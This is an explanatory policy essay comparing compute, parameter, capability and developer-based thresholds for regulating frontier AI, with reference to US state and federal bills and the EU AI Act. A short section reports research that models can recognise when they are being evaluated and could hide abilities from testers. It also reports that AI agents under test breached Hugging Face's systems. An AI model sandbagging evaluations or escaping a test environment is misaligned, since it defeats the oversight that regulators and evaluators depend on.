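| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year |
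| US Treasury investment rule | In force since January 2025 | More than 10²³ FLOP to notify, more than 10²⁵ for a ban | Investors notify the Treasury or stay out of certain deals |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also attaches safety duties to training compute, and the government set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP by decree. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the same threshold in S.2938, a 2025 bill that would put advanced systems through a federal evaluation programme. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, drafted an international agreement that would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

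Compute is therefore the dominant metric in rules aimed at the most powerful models, and none of these texts uses a parameter count as its main test. Laws about particular uses of AI are different. *Beyond FLOPs* contrasts the frontier laws with a 2024 Colorado law that covers systems, whatever their size, that make or strongly influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans and housing.

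The repeated use of 10²⁶ is weak evidence that the number is right, because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used it in 2023 and later drafters mostly borrowed from one another. *Beyond FLOPs* notes that the EU and the United States chose different numbers without explaining either. California does give criteria for a definition. When its Department of Technology recommends changes, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria are close to the advantages that Heim and Koessler claim for compute, but a parameter count would also do well on all of them.

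### Compute spent after pre-training

Most of the research linking compute to ability concerns pre-training. Developers now also improve models through later training and by letting them reason longer before answering. Longer reasoning uses more inference compute, the arithmetic a model performs while people are using it. A user who lets a model reason for ten times as long may get a much better answer from the same model.

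Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that this threatens most AI laws aimed at frontier models. Article 51 refers to the cumulative computation used to train a model, and he thinks that phrase would have to stretch "quite far" to capture the source of a reasoning model's ability. The American definitions also cover only training. A parameter threshold would do no better, because thinking for longer doesn't add parameters.

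Caputo also considers what would happen if pre-training stopped producing better models. He cites an estimate that the world has around 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and describes reports that leading companies were disappointed with their latest large training runs. If these companies stalled, many more could catch up, and regulators would find it harder to know which to watch.

That has not happened so far. ByteDance and xAI are considering ten-trillion-parameter runs, which suggests they think larger models still have more to offer. Caputo's narrower point, that ability now comes from several sources, has held up better. He also expects developers to look for new ways to turn compute into ability, so large computing resources would still be worth watching even if pre-training mattered less.

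Lawmakers have dealt with part of the problem by also counting the compute used in later training, such as fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler advised against this in 2024. They reported that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of, so including it would rarely change the total by much. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and recalculating the total each time would be a burden.

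But the small amount of compute that improvements after pre-training use is also a reason for concern. According to Heim and Koessler, these improvements can raise ability as much as multiplying the training compute by five to 20. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could then perform like an unimproved one trained with up to 2 × 10²⁶, with hardly any change in its official total. Heim and Koessler suggest basing the threshold on finished products such as ChatGPT and leaving a margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements.

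The advice to count only pre-training compute now looks dated because it predates companies' large-scale use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. California's broader definition is safer. It places little extra burden on a developer if later training is small, and it includes that compute if later training grows.

### Synthetic data and distillation

A developer can also benefit from compute that someone else used. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one, which can give it powerful abilities with a fraction of the usual FLOP. *Beyond FLOPs* treats this as one of the main reasons training compute can understate what a model can do.

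The EU counts some of this work. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists synthetic data generation, in which a model writes training material, alongside pre-training and fine-tuning. This probably adds little to the total. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, so writing a trillion tokens with Kimi K3 would take around 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2% of the EU threshold for systemic risk. That figure excludes the much larger amount of compute used to train Kimi K3 itself.

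New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model even if their own training took less than 10²⁶ operations. The amended law dropped this provision along with the cost test, and California's law never had one. A company could therefore distil a capable model from a leading one and remain below the threshold in both states.

A parameter threshold has the same weakness, since distilled models are usually smaller than the models they learn from. Restoring New York's distillation clause would address this more directly than switching to another measure of size. But it would be hard to prove that a developer had used another company's outputs, especially if the developer had collected them without permission.

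### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Thousands of companies adapt models that they didn't train. If the original developer's compute counted toward each company's total, a start-up that spent a few hundred dollars adjusting a very large open model could have the same duties as a frontier laboratory.

Under EU rules, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also gives a fixed threshold for models with systemic risk of one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Very few companies use that much compute to adapt a model.

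California's failed 2024 bill, SB 1047, used a fixed number for fine-tuning instead. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have produced a new covered model, and using less would have produced a "derivative" of the old one. SB 53 has no separate figure for fine-tuning. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10²⁶-operation threshold, which seems to exempt a company that only makes light changes to someone else's model.

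These rules protect small companies, but they are based on the assumption that a modification matters in proportion to its compute. Heim and Koessler's own figures suggest that improvements that use little compute can help a model as much as multiplying its original training compute by five to 20. If so, modest fine-tuning could also give a model a dangerous skill that its first developer never tested for, and the one-third rule would usually miss the change.

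### Efficiency and dangerous small models

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below even the EU's threshold. *Beyond FLOPs* gives the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as conventional models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

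Compute thresholds can let dangerous models through as time passes. They can also catch too many models, because large training runs become cheaper and more common. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

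Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually, which gives regulators time to respond. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that the most advanced abilities tend to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Examining those models gives governments and companies a chance to prepare before the same abilities spread to models trained with less compute. These arguments support using a threshold for early warning, but they are a poor defence of using one to keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation, since models below the threshold will eventually have that ability too.

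Compute thresholds are less useful for guarding against specialised models. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools for biology generally need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models, and that data quality matters much more. To allow for this, the Treasury rule prohibits some investments at 10²⁴ FLOP, instead of 10²⁵, when a system is trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for such tools, because one low enough to include them would cover many developers.

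California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar concern when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In that law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary.

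*Beyond FLOPs* also warns that thresholds might lead some companies to favour designs that use less compute simply to avoid regulation, or to stop training early and release a model with more errors and biases than necessary. This is plausible for a company just above the threshold, but less likely for the leading developers, whose products compete on ability. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish documents and report incidents, and releasing a deliberately inferior model would probably cost them far more than complying.

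## The case for measuring capabilities

Neither a model's size nor the computation used to train it is harmful in itself. Lawmakers count parameters or FLOP because those numbers give some idea of the model's capabilities. A capability threshold is instead based on tests of what the model can do. For example, such a rule might cover any model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, whether it has ten billion parameters or ten trillion.

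A capability-based rule still works when developers learn to achieve the same ability with a smaller model. It also excludes a huge model that only translates between languages. Thresholds based on size make mistakes in both directions. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, warn that a compute threshold can miss small AI systems built into critical infrastructure and catch compute-intensive models that few institutions rely on.

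Even the EU's AI Act, the best-known law with a compute threshold, is aimed at capabilities. The threshold only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this definition is relative, a model could drop out of the category when better ones appear, without becoming any safer. Hacker and colleagues also question why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should count as a systemic risk only when it comes from the most advanced models. A threshold based on a specific harmful capability avoids both problems.

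### From a harm to a duty

Most capability thresholds in use are in companies' own safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, is a good example of how to build such a threshold. The details here are from the version in effect in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

The first step is to name a harm, in this case mass deaths from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The next is to name an ability that would make it more likely. Anthropic's policy described this as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. It gave an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background.

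To measure a capability, a developer needs a test. In one Anthropic test, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Experts gave the internet-only group's plans an average score of 25% and the Claude group's 63%.

A test score is hard to interpret without a threshold. Anthropic had judged that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times would add significant risk. The improvement with Claude Opus 4 was just under 2.8 times. But each group had only about ten people, so the margin of error was wide, and Anthropic decided that it could not rule out the dangerous ability.

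The last step is to attach a duty to the ability. Under the policy, a model with this ability needed stronger protection against theft of its weights, and filters to block help with weapons. Anthropic applied both to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It could do so because it was interpreting its own policy. A regulator enforcing the same threshold as law would have had to allow the model without these protections, unless the law required the developer to prove the ability was absent.

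### Where the pass mark comes from

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that deciding how much help is too much should start from a risk threshold, which states how likely and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. Other industries already use such thresholds. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

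To get from a risk threshold to a capability threshold, a company or regulator works out the steps by which a model could lead to the harm, then looks for the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. Suppose that ten people a year try to make a certain weapon, and that each has a one-in-10,000 chance of success. These numbers are invented, but they show the method. The expected number of successes is

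10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 per year,

or one every thousand years. If the government will accept at most 0.002, the capability threshold should be where a model doubles an attacker's chance of success. If safeguards kept half of the attackers from using the model, the threshold could rise to three times the original chance.

The example also shows why the method is hard to rely on. If 100 people a year were trying instead of ten, the risk would already be five times the limit with no AI involved. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. They also found that companies in 2024 mostly based their policies on whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention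 to how likely that harm was, which can make a threshold too strict.

In their scheme, as in Heim and Koessler's, compute is only a first filter, and test results determine whether a model needs further safeguards. Koessler and colleagues say the three types of threshold are "not substitutes for each other".

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill uses a compute threshold to select the systems that would go through federal testing. Such a law could use a parameter threshold instead, but that threshold could not replace the tests.

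### Before there is a model to test

A developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so under a capability threshold it can't know before training starts whether it must notify the government or protect the weights. It could know this under a threshold based on parameters or compute. Developers can test the copies they save during training, but the final stages may add abilities that those copies lacked.

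Companies can also forecast capabilities. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In early November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

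This suits a cautious company, but a regulator would find it much harder to prove that a less cautious one should have made the same forecast. Koessler and colleagues' reply is therefore better for lawmaking. They would use a simple measure to decide who must give notice and test the model later.

### Abilities that tests miss

When a model fails a test, the testers could not get it to do something. Someone else might manage it with better prompts, software tools, or a little more training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimate that such improvements can be worth five to 20 times the original training compute.

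Testers can reduce the problem by trying hard to bring out a model's abilities, as Anthropic did when it removed the safeguards from Claude Opus 4. They can also leave a margin below the pass mark and repeat the tests when better tools appear. Repeating the tests is much less useful after a developer has released the weights, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies, so an open model needs a wider margin.

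The law can cover models that lack a dangerous ability but could easily be modified to gain it, as President Biden's 2023 order did. Courts would then have to decide what counts as an easy modification.

### Models that recognise a test

Even careful testing relies on a model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, has said that tests show frontier models can deceive people and can tell when someone is testing them, according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’* by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe.

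*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured the second of these abilities by asking models which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but it could hide an ability from the testers, and a good result would then prove very little.

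Models can also break out of a test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test revealed a dangerous ability, but regulators would not want to discover such abilities through real breaches.

Independent testing addresses part of the problem. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, as summarised on congress.wiki, provides for classified third-party assessments and "blind model evaluations", where feasible. Keeping the questions secret would stop a developer from training its model on the answers. The model could still detect that a scenario looks artificial, so testers would also need realistic settings and evidence from actual use.

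None of this affects a parameter count, which stays the same however the model behaves. A capability threshold targets the right property but depends on evidence that the model can distort, and this problem may get worse as models improve.

### Tests that become too easy

Tests also can't rule out a dangerous ability once a model reaches the top of them. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had done so on most of its automated tests for doing AI research independently, and the company relied partly on a survey of its own staff instead. Few people would want a legal duty to depend on the opinions of a company's employees, even if those who use a model every day may know it well.

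A law can allow for tests becoming outdated by defining the ability and letting an agency choose the tests. A definition such as "can help a novice make a biological weapon" means the same thing after the original test is no longer useful. The agency would need enough expert staff to write new tests as quickly as developers release new models, a substantial cost that a parameter threshold avoids.

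Some harms would not show up in any test of a single model. Hacker and colleagues give the example of many employers, lenders and online platforms using the same leading language model, which has a slight bias. The bias might do little damage in one company, but across all of them it could shut the same people out of jobs and loans. Financial firms using similar models might also all react to a market shock in the same way and make it worse. A model with ordinary abilities could cause either problem, so a capability threshold needs an additional rule that accounts for how many people and institutions use the model.

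### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A criminal law needs wording that a court can apply to a defendant, whereas a company can refine its policy as it learns more. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, shows how difficult such wording is to write. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before deploying it.

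The sponsors' announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The definition also covers AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, which includes overthrowing the federal government. It contains no figure for parameters or compute.

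Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses a broader definition than the announcement. It covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI that only equalled humans would count under the summary but not under the announcement. Neither version specifies which domains count, or whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Today's models already beat most people at many written tasks but can't do most physical work, so these details could decide whether the ban applies to them.

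The bill also bans systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason, the first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

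Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any of these traits, even for use inside a company. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies have already built. Its best evidence is the sponsors' announcement, which says current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list. The trait of deceiving humans seems even broader, since any chatbot that can bluff in a card game has some capacity to deceive.

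The sponsors could reply that they mean to stop the companies at the frontier, so the definition should cover today's leading models. Some employees at AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes the technology will produce medical breakthroughs. Because the bill lists traits without saying what level of each would count, it is hard to tell which systems would remain legal. In terms of the Anthropic example, the bill names the harm and the ability and imposes a very heavy duty, but it has no test or pass mark to determine when that duty applies.

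Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, goes further and says that no technical, scientific or legal definition can determine when a model has become superintelligent. That is a good reason to doubt a ban on superintelligence itself, but a weaker objection to rules about specific abilities, because testers can measure, though imperfectly, whether a model finds security flaws or helps novices plan a weapon.

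Casar now seems to favour a narrower law. In an interview released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, would be an important priority in the next Congress. Such a bill would leave fewer traits to argue about, but its sponsors would still have to define recursive self-improvement. Reason points out that the existing bill uses the term only once and never defines it.

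Other proposals are also loosely worded. Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a 2026 proposal in the House of Representatives, would extend a legal definition to AI that "may possess" certain capabilities, such as the ability to threaten the continuity of government. It also lists "indicator properties of self awareness". A developer could hardly prove that its model could not have such a property, and a regulator would find it just as hard to prove the opposite, which would leave both sides with much to dispute in court.

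A ban on certain physical products can make clear what it covers. The US assault weapons ban of 1994 named particular guns and listed visible features, such as a folding stock. A parameter threshold is similarly clear. For a capability threshold to come close, lawmakers would have to name the ability in the law and require an agency to publish the test and pass mark before anyone could face a penalty.

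### The Call for Control

Governments have also discussed capability thresholds internationally. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* alongside the UN General Assembly. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. According to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, the leaders propose that companies publish safety protocols, with mandatory testing and outside review, and that governments report serious incidents to one another.

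The leaders also asked the UN to consider a body that could set standards, check compliance and call governments together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. That agency's inspectors can measure uranium, whereas an AI agency would have to rely on tests that models can detect or become too capable for. Outside review would help, because a company that tests its own models has an interest in a low score.

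Under this proposal, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting rather than a ban, so governments could accept a less certain test than they would for a prison sentence. They would still have to agree on which abilities count. The Tribune urges India to help define "capability threshold" before the United States and China settle it between themselves. None of the three countries signed the declaration. Days later, the United States and China agreed to set up their own channel for reporting AI incidents, without making clear what kind of incident would be serious enough to use it.

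## The case for regulating the developer

Parameters, compute and capabilities are all properties of a model. A government could instead apply its rules to any developer above a certain size. Nobody would then need to count a model's parameters, and a company would have the same duties whether it trained one enormous model or a dozen small ones.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest argument for regulating the developer. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They note that American regulators mostly approve medicines one product at a time, because little that a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory can make it more dangerous. But a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe financial product risky, so regulators supervise the whole institution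 and often set stricter rules for larger ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank, because it keeps changing its models, connecting them to other software and using them in its own work.

### Risks outside any one model

Some of the dangers they describe have nothing to do with a model's properties. A developer might guard a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent these failures. A rule about models over ten trillion parameters would not cover any of them.

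Other dangers come from several models working together. Suppose a developer has a very capable model that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker one that has some. The pair might be unsafe even if each model is fairly safe alone. Developers also run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel on one task. A ten-trillion-parameter threshold would exempt each of a hundred different models with 100 billion parameters, even though together they have ten trillion.

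A company could also use a model internally before releasing it, to trade on financial markets, monitor its own security or help build the next model. If the model had hidden faults, it could pass them on to its successor before going on sale. A law whose duties begin at sale would apply too late to prevent this.

Regulating the developer also reduces the need to define a "new" model. Companies often make one by adjusting or combining old ones, and requiring a full safety report after every small change would be absurd. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found. It would also report any decision likely to make its systems much more capable, whether or not it called the result a new model.

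### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to compute thresholds mainly because the thresholds miss capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, which beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. It was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They also ask whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether all use counts as training if a model keeps learning while people use it. State legislatures might answer these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

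A parameter count avoids most of these questions because a failed run adds no parameters. But it doesn't solve the problem of o1-mini, and a ten-trillion-parameter threshold would probably miss such models by a wider margin than a compute threshold does.

Another objection to capability thresholds is that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. That would be especially harmful now, when the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about these risks.

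Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must aim at models that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, which excludes work on a narrow tool such as an insurance-claims system. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and say a law could count spending on computing alone.

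A threshold based on research spending is harder to avoid than one based on model size. A developer can often make a model smaller without losing much ability, but it can't easily cut its research budget and keep up with its rivals. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the technology, so legislators would need to revise the threshold less often. The threshold is high enough that start-ups would be exempt.

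The trigger's weak point is the accounting, because a cloud company that buys chips both to rent out and to train its own models would have to decide how much of the cost was research. The trigger also doesn't cover every developer of very large models. Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $70 million, so $1 billion would pay for about 14 of them. A company that needed only one and kept its other costs down could stay well below the $1 billion threshold.

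### Revenue tests in state laws

Existing laws combine a model test with a developer test. California's SB 53 imposes basic duties on every developer that trains a model above the law's compute threshold. It adds more for a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

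A large developer must write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. This duty is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan want, because it applies even if no outsider uses the model. They call this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step, though it has the usual faults of a compute threshold.

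The $500 million figure was a political compromise. An earlier version of the bill used $100 million, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the increase among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. It exempted universities doing academic research (JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*). The 2026 amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue threshold (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). New York also requires large developers to file a statement naming certain owners and to pay a share of the oversight office's costs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI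 Developers* (2026).

Illinois adopted the same $500 million threshold in July 2026, in a law that takes effect in January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). A Utah bill with the same combination of compute and revenue criteria failed after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

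A second test, based on revenue, becomes more useful as large training runs become common. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue threshold would limit the heavier duties to the richer developers of these models.

### The federal bills

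The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft, also used a $500 million revenue threshold to define large developers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the state laws, it set a revenue minimum for ordinary frontier developers as well (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

In the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, moved closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea by adding AI spending to the test. It keeps the compute threshold and creates two higher tiers, based on the previous 36 months:

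- A large developer has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large developer has gross revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

$1 billion over 36 months averages about $333 million a year, a third of the rate in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their precautions were adequate, and give it access to unredacted records at any time (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)).

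Spending is a better guide than revenue to who is building powerful AI. A laboratory funded by investors could train a frontier model while earning almost no revenue, and California would not class it as large. The FRONTIER Act only partly solves this, because its higher tiers require a developer to meet both a spending and a revenue condition. A developer that spent $5 billion but earned $40 million would fall outside both tiers, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it if it spent more than $1 billion in a year.

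The tiers may still change. Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, but the full text was not yet public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Matching the threshold to its purpose

California had expert advice on this choice before it passed SB 53. Governor Newsom asked for a study in September 2024, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). *The California Report* sorts thresholds into four types and compares each with a rule from another field.

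| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Similar rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US employers with ten or fewer workers are partly exempt from keeping injury logs |
| The cost of development | Cost of training compute | US factories need a permit if they could emit more than a set tonnage of a pollutant |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | US limit on lead in children's products |
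| The impact | Number of commercial users | EU rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users |

A parameter count fits best with the model-level measures, although it describes how a model is built and the table's example describes what a model can do.

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to start from the purpose of the rule. If they want to protect start-ups, they can use revenue or the number of employees. If they worry about misuse of a particular ability, they should test for it, and if they worry about disruption across society, they should look at how widely people use the model. Lawmakers should then weigh timing, ease of measurement and outside verification, much the same criteria SB 53 later set for changing its definitions. An earlier New York AI policy shows why verification matters, because it let companies decide whether it applied to them and very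 few complied.

The report calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" in the current industry. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build a very influential model, and even Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by number of employees. A large company in another industry, however, might qualify just for experimenting with AI. Like Heim and Koessler, the report would use compute at most as an initial filter. It considers thresholds based on risk tests and impact promising, but notes that there is no agreement on which tests to trust and that developers of downloadable models may not know who uses them.

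This criticism applies more to company-wide revenue than to AI spending. It also applies less to SB 53 than it first appears to, because California uses compute to identify the models covered and revenue only to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

### Companies the test would miss

*More on SB 53*, a newsletter article written before the law passed, argues that the revenue exemption contradicts the law's reasoning. If a model trained with 10²⁶ operations is dangerous, it does not become safer because a small company trained it. The article accepts the practical argument for the exemption, which is that expensive duties could protect established companies from new competitors. Under SB 53, a small frontier developer must still report serious incidents but need not publish a plan for preventing them.

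Government laboratories are harder to regulate. One funded from a government budget may have no revenue, so a spending test would suit it better than a revenue test. But no American law could make a foreign government's laboratory comply, whether the law used a spending test or a parameter threshold. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act also exclude lawful US government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

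Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many models behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this. They favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, because strict limits on possessing or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They still think the largest developers would need special rules, because new dangers would tend to appear at those developers first.

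The opposite complaint is that a developer test burdens large companies whose AI is harmless. *More on SB 53* counts about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million, including banks, hospitals and shops. The law would affect almost none of them, because it applies only to companies that train a frontier model themselves, and the article expects most to license one instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger has no model test, so it could cover a company that spent billions on general AI and produced nothing dangerous. Covering such a company seems acceptable if its duty is to disclose what it is doing, but harder to justify if it must obtain a licence.

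A developer might also split its research among several subsidiaries, each just below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example under banking rules on common control. They add that with so few frontier developers, such a split would be obvious. SB 53 combines the revenue of companies under direct or indirect common control.

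The FRONTIER Act's July text defines affiliates only as entities connected "through an intermediary". Read literally, this could exclude a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A court might well read it more broadly, but the revised bill could avoid the problem by copying California's definition. Neither definition clearly covers a large company that pays a start-up to train a model but does not control the start-up.

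Timing can also create a gap. California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue rose from $300 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act would apply its test every month, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger includes planned spending.

### A ten-trillion-parameter model that anyone can download

A developer test works best while the developer keeps control of the model. Suppose a large company trained a model with ten trillion parameters and put the weights online. California would require a framework and a summary of the company's risk assessments by the time of release. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so if the company had already been selling access to the model, it would need to publish a new report.

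After that, other people would have the model, and most of them would owe no duties under these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law does not cover companies that only host someone else's model or build applications on it. A cloud company earning $100 billion a year could run the model for millions of customers without becoming a frontier developer.

SB 53 is less clear about people who modify someone else's model. It seems to exempt them if their changes are light, and *More on SB 53* reads it that way too, but one of the article's readers asked why the original training run would not count toward the modifier's total.

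If someone else modifies a model and makes it dangerous, probably nobody would have to report on the modified version, because the reporting duty arises when a frontier developer deploys a model. The article also raises the concern that the original developer might have to report on modifications it may not know about, but that seems unlikely for the same reason.

If the original developer were foreign, the state laws could still apply. Crowell & Moring says they cover any frontier developer whose models people in those states can use. But a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States, and it couldn't recall the downloaded copies.

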